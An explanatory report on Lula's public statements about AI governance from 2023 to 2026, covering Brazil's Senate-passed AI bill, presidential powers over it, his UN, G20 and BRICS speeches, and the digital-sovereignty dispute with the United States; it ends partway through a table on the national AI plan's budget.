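# Lula's public statements on AI regulation and Brazil's AI bill, 2023–2025

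## What is Brazil's AI bill, and what can a president do about it?

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, known in Brazil as Lula, is a former metalworker and union leader who helped found the Workers' Party (PT) in 1980. He was president for two terms, from 2003 to the end of 2010, and began a third on 1 January 2023 after beating the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro. Voters elected him to a fourth on 25 October 2026. For most of his third term, a bill for a general law on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023 (the AI bill), was before Congress. Lula did not write it. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but it is not law because the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies (the Chamber), has postponed its vote. How much of this a president could have changed depends on the bill's contents and a few articles of the 1988 Constitution.

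### Where the bill came from

By 2022 the Senate had several short AI bills, including a ten-article text from the Chamber that consisted mostly of principles and left regulation to sector agencies. That year the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a fuller bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, led the commission, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Zanatta and Rielli write for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group that helped draft the bill and campaigned for it, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

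Pacheco introduced the bill on 3 May 2023, according to *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. He adopted the jurists' draft "in large measure", according to the Senate AI committee's report in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024). The Senate had created that temporary committee at his request on 15 August 2023. Two days later its chair, Carlos Viana, named Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who decides which amendments go into the text. Gomes, an opposition senator from Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, held that role for the next sixteen months.

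Senators filed 198 amendments in committee. In *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), the law firm Covington counted five extensions of the deadline and 85 amendments in the final committee text. The firm called the bill a priority for both Lula's administration and the leaders of Congress.

Most of the larger changes loosened the bill's requirements. In mid-2024 the committee dropped the plan for a single central authority. In November, Zanatta and Rielli report, Gomes removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, after requests from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). In his draft of 28 November, *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes also turned a compulsory risk self-assessment into a voluntary "good practice" and wrote that the text was moving away from Europe's precautionary approach. Covington nevertheless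 describes the bill as modelled on the EU's AI Act. Both descriptions are accurate, because the bill uses European-style risk tiers but attaches looser obligations to them than the jurists first proposed.

The last round of cuts came on the day of the committee vote, 5 December 2024. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), show Gomes removing the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list, saying the wording was too generic and could harm free expression. He also added Article 77, under which only a separate law may regulate the circulation of online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. The Senate therefore took much of the platform question out of the AI bill before passing it, which matters when reading statements in which Lula discusses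 AI and the large platforms together.

The full Senate approved the text on 10 December 2024 by symbolic vote, without a roll call, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reported. The official file, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators as opposed: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

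### What the Senate passed

The bill's duties increase with risk, and Article 13 bans uses of AI whose risk is "excessive". Nobody may build or use AI to induce people to harm themselves or others, to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end, to predict from someone's traits or past conduct whether they will commit a crime, or to make child sexual abuse material. The article also bans autonomous weapons, and it bans the state from scoring citizens for access to services where the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate. Police may not run real-time facial recognition in public places, but the exceptions are wide: criminal investigations with a judge's authorisation, searches for missing persons, certain crimes in progress and the recapture of fugitives.

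Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, which include control of water and power networks, student admissions, hiring and firing, eligibility for essential services and benefits, emergency dispatch, aids to judges, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and border control. Regulators may add to the list. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) had also included credit scoring, which is missing from Zanatta and Rielli's list for the 2024 text. Other uses carry few duties. The law does not cover purely private, non-commercial use, national defence, or research before a product reaches the market.

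People's rights under the bill also depend on the level of risk. Everyone affected by an AI system has a right to know they are dealing with one, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. Only people affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. In Pacheco's original bill, those further rights did not depend on a system being classified as high-risk. *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide from FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, concedes that the restriction may leave gaps in protection but defends it on the grounds that human review of every automated decision would be expensive.

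The bill requires developers of generative AI to mark synthetic content. For models that pose "systemic risk", they must also describe the model, document its risks and summarise its training data, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' summary for deputies, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. A preliminary risk assessment is compulsory for generative systems but optional for most others, according to the same summary.

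The bill's copyright chapter was among its most contested. Developers that train AI on protected works must publish a summary of the works they used and pay the rights holders, but only those resident in Brazil. Rights holders may refuse the use of their works and bargain collectively over the price, which must take the developer's size into account. Research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and schools are exempt if they obtained the works lawfully, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

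Regulators can respond to breaches by issuing warnings, imposing fines, or suspending or prohibiting data processing. Fines can reach R$50 million or 2% of turnover, according to Marcasur's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, a law firm's note.

The National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network, handles enforcement. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates it and makes rules for activities that have no regulator of their own. Sector regulators, such as the Central Bank and the telecoms and health agencies, keep authority over their own fields. The bill also creates two panels, a council for cooperation among regulators (CRIA) and a committee of scientists and experts (CECIA).

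### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The software company is the "developer" and the chain is the "applicator", the party that uses the system for its own benefit. The tool is high-risk because recruitment and screening are on the Article 14 list. Neither firm has to run the preliminary assessment that would establish this, but under Gomes's November draft the authorities could demand one or reclassify the system themselves.

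Before the tool goes into service, the firms must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and how the firms will prevent or repair any damage. They divide this work by role, because the developer knows the training data and the chain knows which jobs it is filling and who applies. Both firms also have to test the tool, document it, reduce bias and decide how closely a human will supervise it. The assessment's conclusions become public, except for trade secrets.

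A rejected applicant was entitled to know that software was involved. She can ask why it ranked her low, and the answer must be free and in plain language. If the software marked down everyone with a gap in employment, she might argue indirect discrimination, which occurs when a criterion looks neutral but puts one group, such as mothers, at a disadvantage. She can also contest the ranking and ask for a person to review it.

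These protections have weaknesses. Trade secrecy limits the explanation. Pacheco's bill set a fifteen-day deadline for it, renewable once, while the Senate's text requires it only within a "reasonable" time and leaves the details to the regulator. Gomes's draft also waived human supervision where it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, provided the firm finds an effective alternative. Her union has no seat in the impact assessment because Gomes removed that provision, among others. Hiring has no regulator comparable to the telecoms agency, so her complaint would probably go to the ANPD.

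As FIEMG points out, Article 20 of the existing data protection law already lets people request review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The bill would add a human reviewer and the work firms must do beforehand.

### What a president can do

A president has no vote in Congress and cannot amend a senator's bill, but he can influence it through ministers who negotiate and party leaders who file motions. On 5 December 2024, Randolfe Rodrigues, Lula's leader in Congress, and Rogério Carvalho, a PT senator, submitted the requests for urgent treatment that took the AI bill to the Senate floor, where it passed five days later. Such influence can also weaken a bill. Zanatta and Rielli mention pressure, "possibly supported by the federal government", to loosen the article on how regulators add new high-risk uses. The ministries later negotiated over the bill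 in the Chamber.

That fast track came from the Senate's internal rules. Constitutional urgency is much stronger. Under Article 64, paragraph 1, the president may request it only for bills "of his initiative". Each house then has 45 days, and a house that misses the deadline must stop nearly all its other legislative votes until it votes on the bill. Lula could not request constitutional urgency for the AI bill because Pacheco had introduced it.

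Lula had some power over the timetable. Articles 61 and 84 of the Constitution allow the president to propose laws, and nothing in them prevents him from sending Congress a general AI bill of his own, even one that copies the Senate's text, and attaching urgency to it. He might have good political reasons not to. It would offend the senators who had spent two years on their bill, and if the urgent bill blocked the agenda, it would hold up the government's other bills too. Article 62 also allows the president to issue provisional measures, which are decrees with immediate force of law, in cases of "relevance and urgency". These lapse after at most 120 days (not counting recess) unless Congress converts them into law, so they are poorly suited to duties that companies need years to build into their products.

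The president's formal say over the AI bill itself comes at the end. If the Chamber changes the text, Article 65 of the Constitution sends it back to the Senate. Once Congress has finished, Article 66 gives the president fifteen working days to sign or veto the bill, and if he does neither, it counts as signed. He may veto the whole bill or parts of it, but each part must be a complete article, paragraph, item or sub-item, so he cannot strike out single words. He also cannot add anything, so he could not use a veto to restore the lost protections for workers.

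Congress can overturn a presidential veto by an absolute majority in each house, which is 257 deputies and 41 senators. It has done this to Lula, enacting parts of a bill that he had vetoed in 2023 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2384, de 2023*, 2023).

After signing the bill, the president would still have considerable power over how it is carried out. Article 84 lets him issue the decrees that put a law into effect, and according to the Chamber's summary, the executive would choose which sector authorities belong to the SIA and who sits on its panels.

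### Reserved initiative

The constitutional rule of reserved initiative gives the president more power than any of this, and it also puts the AI bill at risk. Any deputy or senator may propose a law on most subjects, but Article 61, paragraph 1, reserves some subjects for the president, including new posts in the federal administration and the creation or abolition of ministries and public bodies. The rule is based on the separation of powers, on the reasoning that whoever runs the administration should decide how it is organized.

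The rule's scope is debatable. A 2001 amendment removed the article's reference to the "structuring and duties" of public bodies, but the Supreme Court has continued to read the rule broadly. In 2016 it upheld a Rio de Janeiro law, proposed by a city councillor, that required security cameras in schools. The court held that legislators may impose costs on the administration as long as they do not change the structure or duties of its bodies or the legal rules governing its staff.

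Under that test, a senator's bill that gives the ANPD a new job across the whole economy looks open to challenge. Pacheco's original was more careful, at least in its definitions, which described the competent authority only as a body of the federal administration. The version that passed names the ANPD, sets up CRIA and CECIA, and gives the Ministry of Labour a role in drafting guidelines.

In the bill's defence, Gomes told the committee that the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies, and his draft specified that no member would be subordinate to another. This argument is persuasive for the sector agencies, which would mostly be applying powers they already hold. It is less persuasive for the ANPD, and least persuasive for the two panels, which do not exist yet. The objection does not apply to the risk tiers, the applicant's rights or the copyright payments, because they bind developers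 and users of AI and do not reorganise the state.

The Supreme Court holds that a president's signature does not cure a defect in who proposed a law, so the bill could still be challenged even if Lula signed it. Article 103 allows many people and groups to challenge a law directly before the court, including any party with a seat in Congress and national business confederations such as the CNI. If a challenge succeeded against the ANPD's role alone, the rejected applicant would keep her right to an explanation and could still go to court, but the agency meant to set the deadlines and hear her complaint would no longer have the authority to do so. The safe remedy is for the president to propose the institutional part himself, which Lula eventually did in a separate governance bill.

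## What did Lula tell the UN, the G20 and BRICS about governing AI?

Lula had few formal powers over the AI bill, but as head of state he could make his own case for AI rules to other governments. From June 2024 he argued at successive summits that every country should take part in governing AI, and by February 2025 he was saying they should do so through the UN. He said much less about what AI developers should be required to do. He did not mention the AI bill in any of his General Assembly speeches between 2023 and 2025.

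### 2023: a speech without AI

By custom, Brazil speaks first in the General Debate, the week each September when national leaders address the UN General Assembly. Lula opened the debate on 19 September 2023, when Brazil's AI bill was four months old, but did not mention AI. The transcript, *Speech by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva* (2023), contains only a few remarks on digital technology. He said that new technologies, supposedly created to bring people closer together, had encouraged racism, intolerance and xenophobia. He also declared a fight against misinformation and cybercrime, and said that apps and platforms should not abolish labour laws.

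He did already have the argument that he would later apply to AI, that countries with little say in an institution also get little out of it. Speaking about inequality, including inequality between states, he complained that negotiations in which all countries have "a voice and vote" had lost momentum. He gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as an example, saying that in the previous year it had made $160 billion in reserve assets available to European countries and $34 billion to African ones.

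### 2024: a seat for every state

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, invited Lula to a 14 June 2024 session of its summit in Puglia, Italy. Verdélio (2024) reported for the state news agency, Agência Brasil, that he proposed global and representative governance of AI there so that its benefits would be "shared by all". He told the leaders that existing governance institutions were "inoperative" in the face of current geopolitics and perpetuated privilege.

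In September he spoke about AI twice in three days at the UN, first at the Summit of the Future on 22 September. Governments there adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that provides for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. In *President Lula's speech at the Summit of the Future opening* (2024), he called the Compact "a starting point" for digital governance that would reduce the inequalities of an economy built on data and soften the impact of technologies such as AI. He welcomed the summit's results but told the delegates that they still lacked "ambition and audacity".

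His longest passage on AI at the UN followed on 24 September, when he opened the General Debate again. In *Speech by President Lula at the opening of the 79th UN General Assembly* (2024), he said that growing asymmetries in AI were leading to "a true oligopoly of knowledge", controlled by a small number of people and companies based in an even smaller number of countries. The English is faithful to the Portuguese original, the United Nations' *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2024), which has "oligopólio do saber".

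He wanted instead an "emancipatory" AI that would also reflect the Global South, loosely the world's developing countries. It would strengthen cultural diversity, respect human rights, protect personal data and promote the integrity of information. "Above all", he wanted it to be a tool for peace and not for war. He also asked for intergovernmental governance of AI "in which all States have a seat".

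Under the intergovernmental governance Lula requested, states would negotiate and decide the rules. Much of the internet instead runs on "multistakeholder" arrangements, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups make decisions alongside governments. Giving every state a seat would also rule out leaving the job to a club such as the G7. In New York, Lula described the kind of AI he hoped for, but not what developers should have to test, publish or stop selling. The AI bill, then less than three months from its Senate vote, dealt with those questions.

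Lula did not say in that passage which organisation should govern AI. The UN is the obvious candidate because nearly every country belongs to it, yet in the same speech he called it "increasingly weakened and paralyzed". Two days earlier he had said that most multilateral bodies lack the authority and means to enforce their decisions. He proposed rewriting the UN Charter, strengthening the General Assembly and reforming the Security Council, and said he had "no illusions" about how hard that would be. Given these criticisms, his case for the UN depended on its broad membership. A seat for every state would give Brazil a voice, but it would not by itself give the UN power over an AI company whose home government refused to cooperate.

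Brazil also chaired the G20, the group of major advanced and emerging economies, in 2024, and Lula tried to draw that group closer to the UN. On 25 September he opened a meeting of its foreign ministers at UN headquarters, the first G20 event there open to every UN member. In *Speech by President Lula at the meeting of G20 Foreign Ministers* (2024), he said this "was not a trivial decision". The main priorities he had announced for the G20 presidency at the UN a year before were social inclusion and the fight against hunger, sustainable development, and reform of global governance. AI was not one of them, though his arguments about it fit under reform of global governance. When the G20 leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 18–19 November 2024, the initiative he had promoted most in advance was a Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty.

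Between those two G20 meetings he addressed BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that has since admitted others. He spoke remotely to its summit in Kazan, Russia, on 23 October. According to the Brazilian foreign ministry's transcript, he compared AI with the unequal supply of vaccines during the pandemic and said that countries could not accept "apartheids" in either. He asked for multilateral frameworks, open to all, "in which the voice of governments prevails over private interests". This was blunter about companies than his September passage on AI governance, where he had lamented the concentration of AI without saying whose interests should prevail.

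### Preparing the BRICS statement

Brazil took over the BRICS presidency in 2025, which gave Lula a chance to turn these requests into a text that other governments would sign. On 26 February he told the "sherpas", the officials who negotiate for the leaders, that Brazil would propose a leaders' declaration on governing AI "for Development". AI was the fifth of six themes in *Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting of Sherpas*. He said that AI must not become the monopoly of a few countries and companies, and that large corporations had no right to "silence and destabilize entire nations with disinformation". He argued that BRICS should put the state "back at the center" of the debate and build fair governance "under the auspices of the United Nations".

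BRICS leaders adopted the declaration in Rio on 6 July 2025. Lula spoke that day in the summit's second session, on multilateralism, economic and financial affairs, and AI, according to the presidency's website (Planalto, 2025). He said that by adopting the declaration, BRICS was sending a "clear and unequivocal message" that new technologies must operate under fair, inclusive and equitable governance. He then warned against letting AI become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation in the hands of the very rich.

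English versions of the sentence disagree on whether Lula said "millionaires" or "billionaires". *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, D'Auria's article on the official BRICS site, quotes him as saying "millionaires". The same reporter's radio script, *BRICS Brasil Bulletin #22*, has "billionaires", as does MercoPress' *IMF and WB "a reversed Marshall Plan" says Lula* (2025), which drew on Agência Brasil. In Portuguese, *Lula defende reforma da OMC*, Lima's (2025) report for the newspaper Correio Braziliense, paraphrases the sentence with "bilionários". Lula had also complained earlier in the speech that three thousand billionaires had gained $6.5 trillion since 2015, so "billionaires" is almost certainly right and "millionaires" a translation error. The difference matters because "billionaires" points to the owners of the largest technology companies, while "millionaires"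 could include a great many people who own no such company.

In his next sentence, which receives less attention, Lula said that progress was not possible without the participation of the private sector and civil society organisations. In Kazan he had wanted governments to prevail over private interests. The two positions are compatible if companies advise and states decide, but he had not offered companies even an advisory role in his earlier summit remarks on AI.

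### What BRICS members agreed to

The *BRICS Leaders’ Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats the UN as the main forum for governing AI. The leaders wrote that governments must avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs" and should strengthen AI governance through the UN system, because it is fully inclusive. Like Lula in his speech, they gave governments the leading role, and they promised close cooperation with companies, civil society, engineers and academics.

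They also defended every country's right to write its own AI rules, build its own research capacity and promote its own digital economy. This is in tension with another passage, which stressed the importance of avoiding regulatory fragmentation. If eleven countries each write their own rules, some fragmentation will follow unless they also agree on common standards. The leaders did call for shared technical standards, on the condition that the process of setting them not exclude smaller companies and developing economies.

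Much of the rest concerns access. The leaders called for international cooperation to make AI technology and critical components easier to obtain, and to remove barriers to financing research in poorer countries. They encouraged open-source development, in which developers publish their work for others to inspect and reuse. Cardoso (2025) led Agência Brasil's report, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, with the open-source call and added that the guidelines would shape the group's position in talks with the richest countries.

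Some passages overlap with the AI bill. The leaders wanted copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI, with room for "fair remuneration mechanisms". The Senate had already passed a chapter of the bill requiring developers to pay rights holders. The leaders also asked for transparency about the inputs and outputs of AI models, independent audits for bias, and human oversight. They called it imperative to safeguard the rights of people affected by digital change, including through job losses. Brazil's senators, by contrast, had let the bill's rapporteur remove its provisions on mass layoffs before they passed it.

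The leaders also included a short passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They asked for ethical research and responsible deployment. They warned that a few actors might control AGI, which would worsen inequality and make other countries technologically dependent. This warning applies Lula's argument about oligopoly to a more powerful technology.

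None of this obliges a member to pass a law. The leaders "agreed on a set of guidelines" that members "should" apply through domestic or international frameworks, and they set no deadline, budget or reporting duty. Their firmest promises were to seek a common position, promote the guidelines in other international forums, and help put into operation the scientific panel and the global dialogue, the two UN initiatives that came out of the Global Digital Compact. They also said they were open to revising the guidelines, with contributions from other developing countries.

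The negotiated text weakened two of Lula's themes. In 2024 he had wanted AI "above all" to serve peace, but the guidelines "strictly refer" to non-military uses, so they put no limit on AI in weapons. The text also omits his references to billionaires. The leaders warned about concentration in general terms and named no company or country, probably to secure agreement in a group that includes China, which has large AI companies. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, writing for the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, described the text as a joint position of Global South countries in the contest over AI. It is quite detailed for a negotiating position, and it gave Brazil support from ten other governments for putting the UN in charge.

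### The UN speech of September 2025

Lula next spoke to BRICS leaders at a virtual summit on 8 September 2025, after relations with the United States had deteriorated. In *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS* (2025), he attacked "tariff blackmail" and then called the digital sphere another central gap in the multilateral system. Without democratic governance, he said, a few companies from a few countries would continue their projects of domination, and without digital sovereignty countries would be open to foreign manipulation. He said he did not want technological isolation and proposed cooperation among nationally based, independent and regulated digital "ecosystems".

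At the UN two weeks later, on 23 September, he talked far more about platforms than about AI. According to the Portuguese transcript, *Discurso do presidente Lula na abertura do Debate Geral* (2025), he argued that the internet could not be a "land without law" and that regulating it did not restrict free expression. He said regulation meant treating what is already illegal offline as illegal online. He praised Brazil's Congress for acting quickly and said he was proud to have enacted one of the world's most advanced laws for protecting children and adolescents online the week before. He added that his government had sent Congress bills to promote competition in digital markets and to attract sustainable data centres.

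In his only sentence on AI, Lula said Brazil was betting on multilateral governance, in line with the Global Digital Compact, to mitigate the technology's risks. He did not name Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which had reached the Chamber of Deputies six months earlier.

Lula was listing achievements, and each was either a law he had signed or a bill his government had sent to Congress. The AI bill was neither, so its omission does not show that he opposed it. He did include unfinished business, since the digital markets and data centre bills were still only proposals. But even while discussing Brazilian digital laws before the General Assembly, he treated the risks of AI as a matter for international agreement and left out the most comprehensive attempt to deal with them at home.

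His attitude to the Compact had also shifted. In September 2024 he treated it as a starting point, praising it but then complaining about timid results. A year later he presented it as the standard that AI governance should follow. He may have lowered his ambitions, or he may have chosen to support the one AI agreement before the whole UN membership. He still wanted the universal forum he had asked for in 2024.

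### New Delhi, February 2026

Lula spoke about AI governance again on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. He was harsher about companies there than in his UN speeches. He argued that a few conglomerates were appropriating the information that citizens, firms and governments produce and giving little back to the societies it came from. Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* quotes him as saying that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few was "not innovation but domination". He pointed to Brazil's national AI plan and to discussions in Congress about attracting data centres. Lula, who faced an election eight months later, also warned that these technologies could distort elections, a point his party emphasised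 in its report, PT's *Lula pede ação global sobre IA e Big Techs*.

ANBA, a Brazilian-Arab news agency, reported that Lula mentioned China's initiative to create an international organisation for AI cooperation, focused on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7. He told the summit that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations". That included the Chinese proposal, even though it came from a BRICS partner and was meant for the countries he says existing institutions neglect.

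## What does Lula mean by digital sovereignty and big-tech power, and what do critics reply?

Lula presented AI to other governments as a matter for the UN. When speaking to Brazilians, he talked about sovereignty, and more often about social media platforms than about AI. He used "sovereignty" to mean both the state's power to make and enforce rules for digital services on its territory and the country's ability to build its own technology. In these statements he made four arguments, which support different kinds of law: Brazil may legislate, judge and enforce online as it does offline; what is illegal offline should be illegal online; a few companies in a few countries hold too much knowledge and infrastructure; and Brazil should build its own AI.

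### Brazilian law for foreign companies

Lula made the argument about state power most often in July and August 2025, in reply to the US president, Donald Trump. On 9 July Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He blamed Brazil's treatment of Bolsonaro, who was on trial for plotting a coup, and trade practices he considered unfair to US companies. His letter, as quoted by the website Bergensia, also complained of "hundreds of SECRET and ILLEGAL censorship orders" against US platforms.

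Lula answered the same day in Planalto's *Press release on unilateral tariff increases by the United States* (2025), rejecting "any form of tutelage" and saying that all companies, domestic or foreign, must comply with Brazilian law to operate in Brazil. On 17 July he said in a televised address, *President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva’s statement to the nation* (2025), that defending sovereignty "also extends to the operation of foreign digital platforms". On 30 July Trump declared a national emergency over Brazil's conduct. Lula responded in Planalto's *Brazil is a sovereign and democratic country* (2025) that any activity affecting people's lives and Brazilian democracy is subject to regulation, including digital platforms. All three statements concern platforms but do not mention AI.

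In late August Trump threatened steep tariffs on countries that regulate or tax US technology firms, as The Brazilian Report's *Trump’s new red line is a risk for Brazil* recounts. Lula replied at a cabinet meeting on 26 August, where he and his ministers wore blue caps reading "Brazil belongs to Brazilians". He said the US government was behaving like the emperor of planet Earth, and that anyone who wants to enter Brazilian territory must answer to the country's Constitution. Correio Braziliense's *Críticas a Trump e exaltação à soberania* (2025) also interprets the remark about entering Brazilian territory as a reference to the platforms.

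As a claim about jurisdiction, this is hard to dispute. Countries routinely make foreign banks and drug companies obey local law, and the same applies to social networks. The United States claims even broader jurisdiction. Martins (2025) notes in *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil’s Efforts to Regulate Tech* that the US Cloud Act of 2018 requires US technology companies to hand over data under court order even when the servers are abroad.

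The US trade office (USTR, 2026) objects that Brazilian courts have ordered platforms to suspend the profiles of US residents, "sometimes globally". An argument from territory supports blocking a post in Brazil, but is not enough on its own to support removing it for a reader in Texas. Lula's statements do not address this more difficult, cross-border case.

Having the right to regulate also doesn't determine what an AI law should contain. Brazil would be equally sovereign whether it passed the Senate's text, the earlier ten-article bill, or no AI law at all. Someone can accept everything Lula said in July 2025 and still think that impact assessments for hiring software are a waste of money.

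The argument was also politically useful. Correio Braziliense reported that the government wanted to build on the popularity Lula had gained by standing up to the tariffs, and that he told ministers to defend sovereignty in every speech. This probably helps explain why Lula gave so much more attention to platforms, which Trump had made a grievance, than to AI, though it doesn't make Lula wrong.

### Regulation or censorship?

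On the day of his television address, Lula told left-wing student activists in Goiás state that Brazil would go ahead with regulating and taxing US technology firms. He called the firms conduits of violence and fake news disguised as free expression, according to Reuters' *Lula says he won't take orders from foreigner Trump, calls tariffs blackmail* (2025). On 12 August he said that a proposal for Congress was ready, according to Reuters' *Brazil's Lula says proposal to regulate social media platforms is ready* (2025). This proposal concerned social media, not AI. He answered the charge of censorship by saying that free expression does not cover aggression and that regulation only applies existing prohibitions to the internet.

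The US government disagreed, and in July 2025 USTR (2025) opened an investigation into what it called "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies", as well as ethanol, deforestation and other matters. It used Section 301, a US law that allows trade retaliation against unfair foreign practices. USTR's notice cited a recent Brazilian Supreme Court vote to make social media companies liable for illegal content.

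In its findings of 1 June 2026, USTR said that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered platforms to take down political content and had forbidden them to tell the account holders. It said courts had fined companies that disobeyed, restricted access to their assets, and in at least one case shut down a site. On 15 July 2026 USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, and its head, Jamieson Greer, accused Brazil of punishing US companies "for refusing to censor political speech". The administration's earlier tariffs, imposed under emergency powers, had ended that February, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Lula had threatened in 2025 to use Brazil's reciprocity law, which permits retaliation, and in August 2026 he began proceedings under it. Savarese (2026) reported in *Lula opens a U.S. tariff fight with big tech in the crosshairs* that Brazil's foreign ministry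 first asked for consultations.

Critics in Brazil make a similar objection. In one speech in the transcripts of the Câmara dos Deputados, the speaker attacked government decrees on platforms for turning the ANPD, the data protection authority, into a "super-body" that polices thought and can fine companies up to 10% of turnover. The speaker also complained that the executive was legislating by decree, based on a Supreme Court decision still under appeal. The Brazilian right had already acted on this concern in the AI bill, when Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur from Bolsonaro's party, removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list.

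Lula's principle is a good answer to anyone who says that all regulation of platforms is censorship, because fraud is still fraud when it happens on Facebook. But his lists of harms go beyond what is plainly illegal. In the television address he put vaccine disinformation beside scams and racism, and in his July press releases he condemned "speeches against human rights". Telling a neighbour something false about a vaccine is not ordinarily a crime, so the principle gives no reason to remove the same falsehood online. To justify removing it, Lula would need a different argument, perhaps about the scale at which platforms spread it.

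The principle "illegal offline, illegal online" also leaves out procedure. Offline, a court usually judges the speaker, who knows about the case and can reply. A secret order to a platform removes that chance. Liability also gives a company a reason to delete whatever looks doubtful, because it pays for leaving an illegal post up but pays nothing for deleting a legal one. USTR has a case on these points, and the principle does not answer it. But USTR overreaches when it treats fines for disobeying a court as an unfair trade practice, because a court that cannot fine a foreign company has little power to make it comply. The US advocacy group Public Citizen also objected to the findings. Its *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* describes the rules Washington condemned as an attempt to limit political misinformation. Lula also had no authority to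 withdraw the orders in a trade negotiation, since they came from judges.

Very little of this dispute concerns the AI bill, which USTR did not list among its findings. After Gomes's changes, the bill mostly governs uses such as hiring, which don't involve political speech. Lula's principle only partly supports the bill. An employer who screens out mothers discriminates whether a manager or a program does the screening, so existing law should cover both. But a duty to test the program before using it has no offline counterpart and needs its own justification.

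The CCIA, a trade association for US technology companies, raised commercial concerns about AI rules in Brazil. It told the US government that the rules would lead to AI applications not being developed there. Global Voices' *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil* (2025) says the CCIA also asked the government to watch for discrimination against US suppliers.

### Too much in too few hands

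Lula complained about concentration chiefly in AI, and mostly at summits, where he spoke of an "oligopoly of knowledge". La Nación's *Brasil prevé invertir USD 4.000 millones en plan de inteligencia artificial* reports that he applied the point to Brazil in July 2024, when he received the national AI plan in Brasília and stressed that the country needed technological sovereignty to depend less on large global firms.

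Lula's complaint is about both economic and political power. A company that dominates a market can overcharge its customers and shut out rivals, and one backed by a powerful government can also resist other countries' laws. Events since 2025 have given Lula some evidence of this political power. Meta's owner, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2025 that he would work with Trump against governments that supposedly persecute US companies. *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (León, 2026) reports that when Washington proposed a further 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and sugar in November 2026, Brazil's government concluded that one aim was to discourage it from regulating big tech. Brazil's government is an interested party, and the same officials thought Washington also wanted a deal on critical minerals. Still, the CCIA's lobbying and Trump's open threat of August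 2025 are some evidence for a link to technology rules.

Even if Lula is right about concentration, a law based on risk is an odd remedy. Biased hiring software harms a rejected applicant equally whether Microsoft or a ten-person firm in Recife wrote it. Testing and paperwork may favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. The AI bill addresses company size only in minor provisions, such as making copyright payments depend on it. Lula's argument leads much more directly to competition law, such as the government's digital markets bill aimed at the largest platforms, and to industrial policy, which can pay for alternatives.

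### An AI plan for Brazil

In March 2024 Lula asked the National Council of Science and Technology for an AI policy that was "genuinamente guarani" ("genuinely Guarani", after the Indigenous people), meaning thoroughly Brazilian. He wanted a feasible policy that Brazil could show the world, according to Jornal da Chapada (2024). The council responded with *IA para o Bem de Todos* (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, 2024), which proposed advanced Portuguese language models trained on national data to "strengthen sovereignty in AI". The plan also provides for a Brazilian supercomputer.

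Lula received Brazil's AI plan on 30 July 2024 at a science conference in Brasília. He called it a milestone, said that Brazil "needs to learn how to soar", and wanted AI to create jobs and train students. In the same speech, he called the regulation of digital platforms urgent because they manage Brazilians' data, according to the Government of Brazil's *Brazil launches a USD 4 billion plan for AI* (2024). He did not mark the shift from AI to platforms, which is one reason reports of his views easily conflate the two.

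The plan's budget is R$23 billion (about US$4.1 billion) for 2024–2028, and 54 of its measures are meant to have an immediate impact. Much of the money is not government spending. The science ministry's breakdown, from MCTI and MCTI's *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, is as follows:

| Source of money | R$ billion |
|---|---|
| Credit, including loans from public development banks | 12.72 |
| Grants from the national science fund | 5.57 |
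| Federal budget, apart from those grants | 2.90 |
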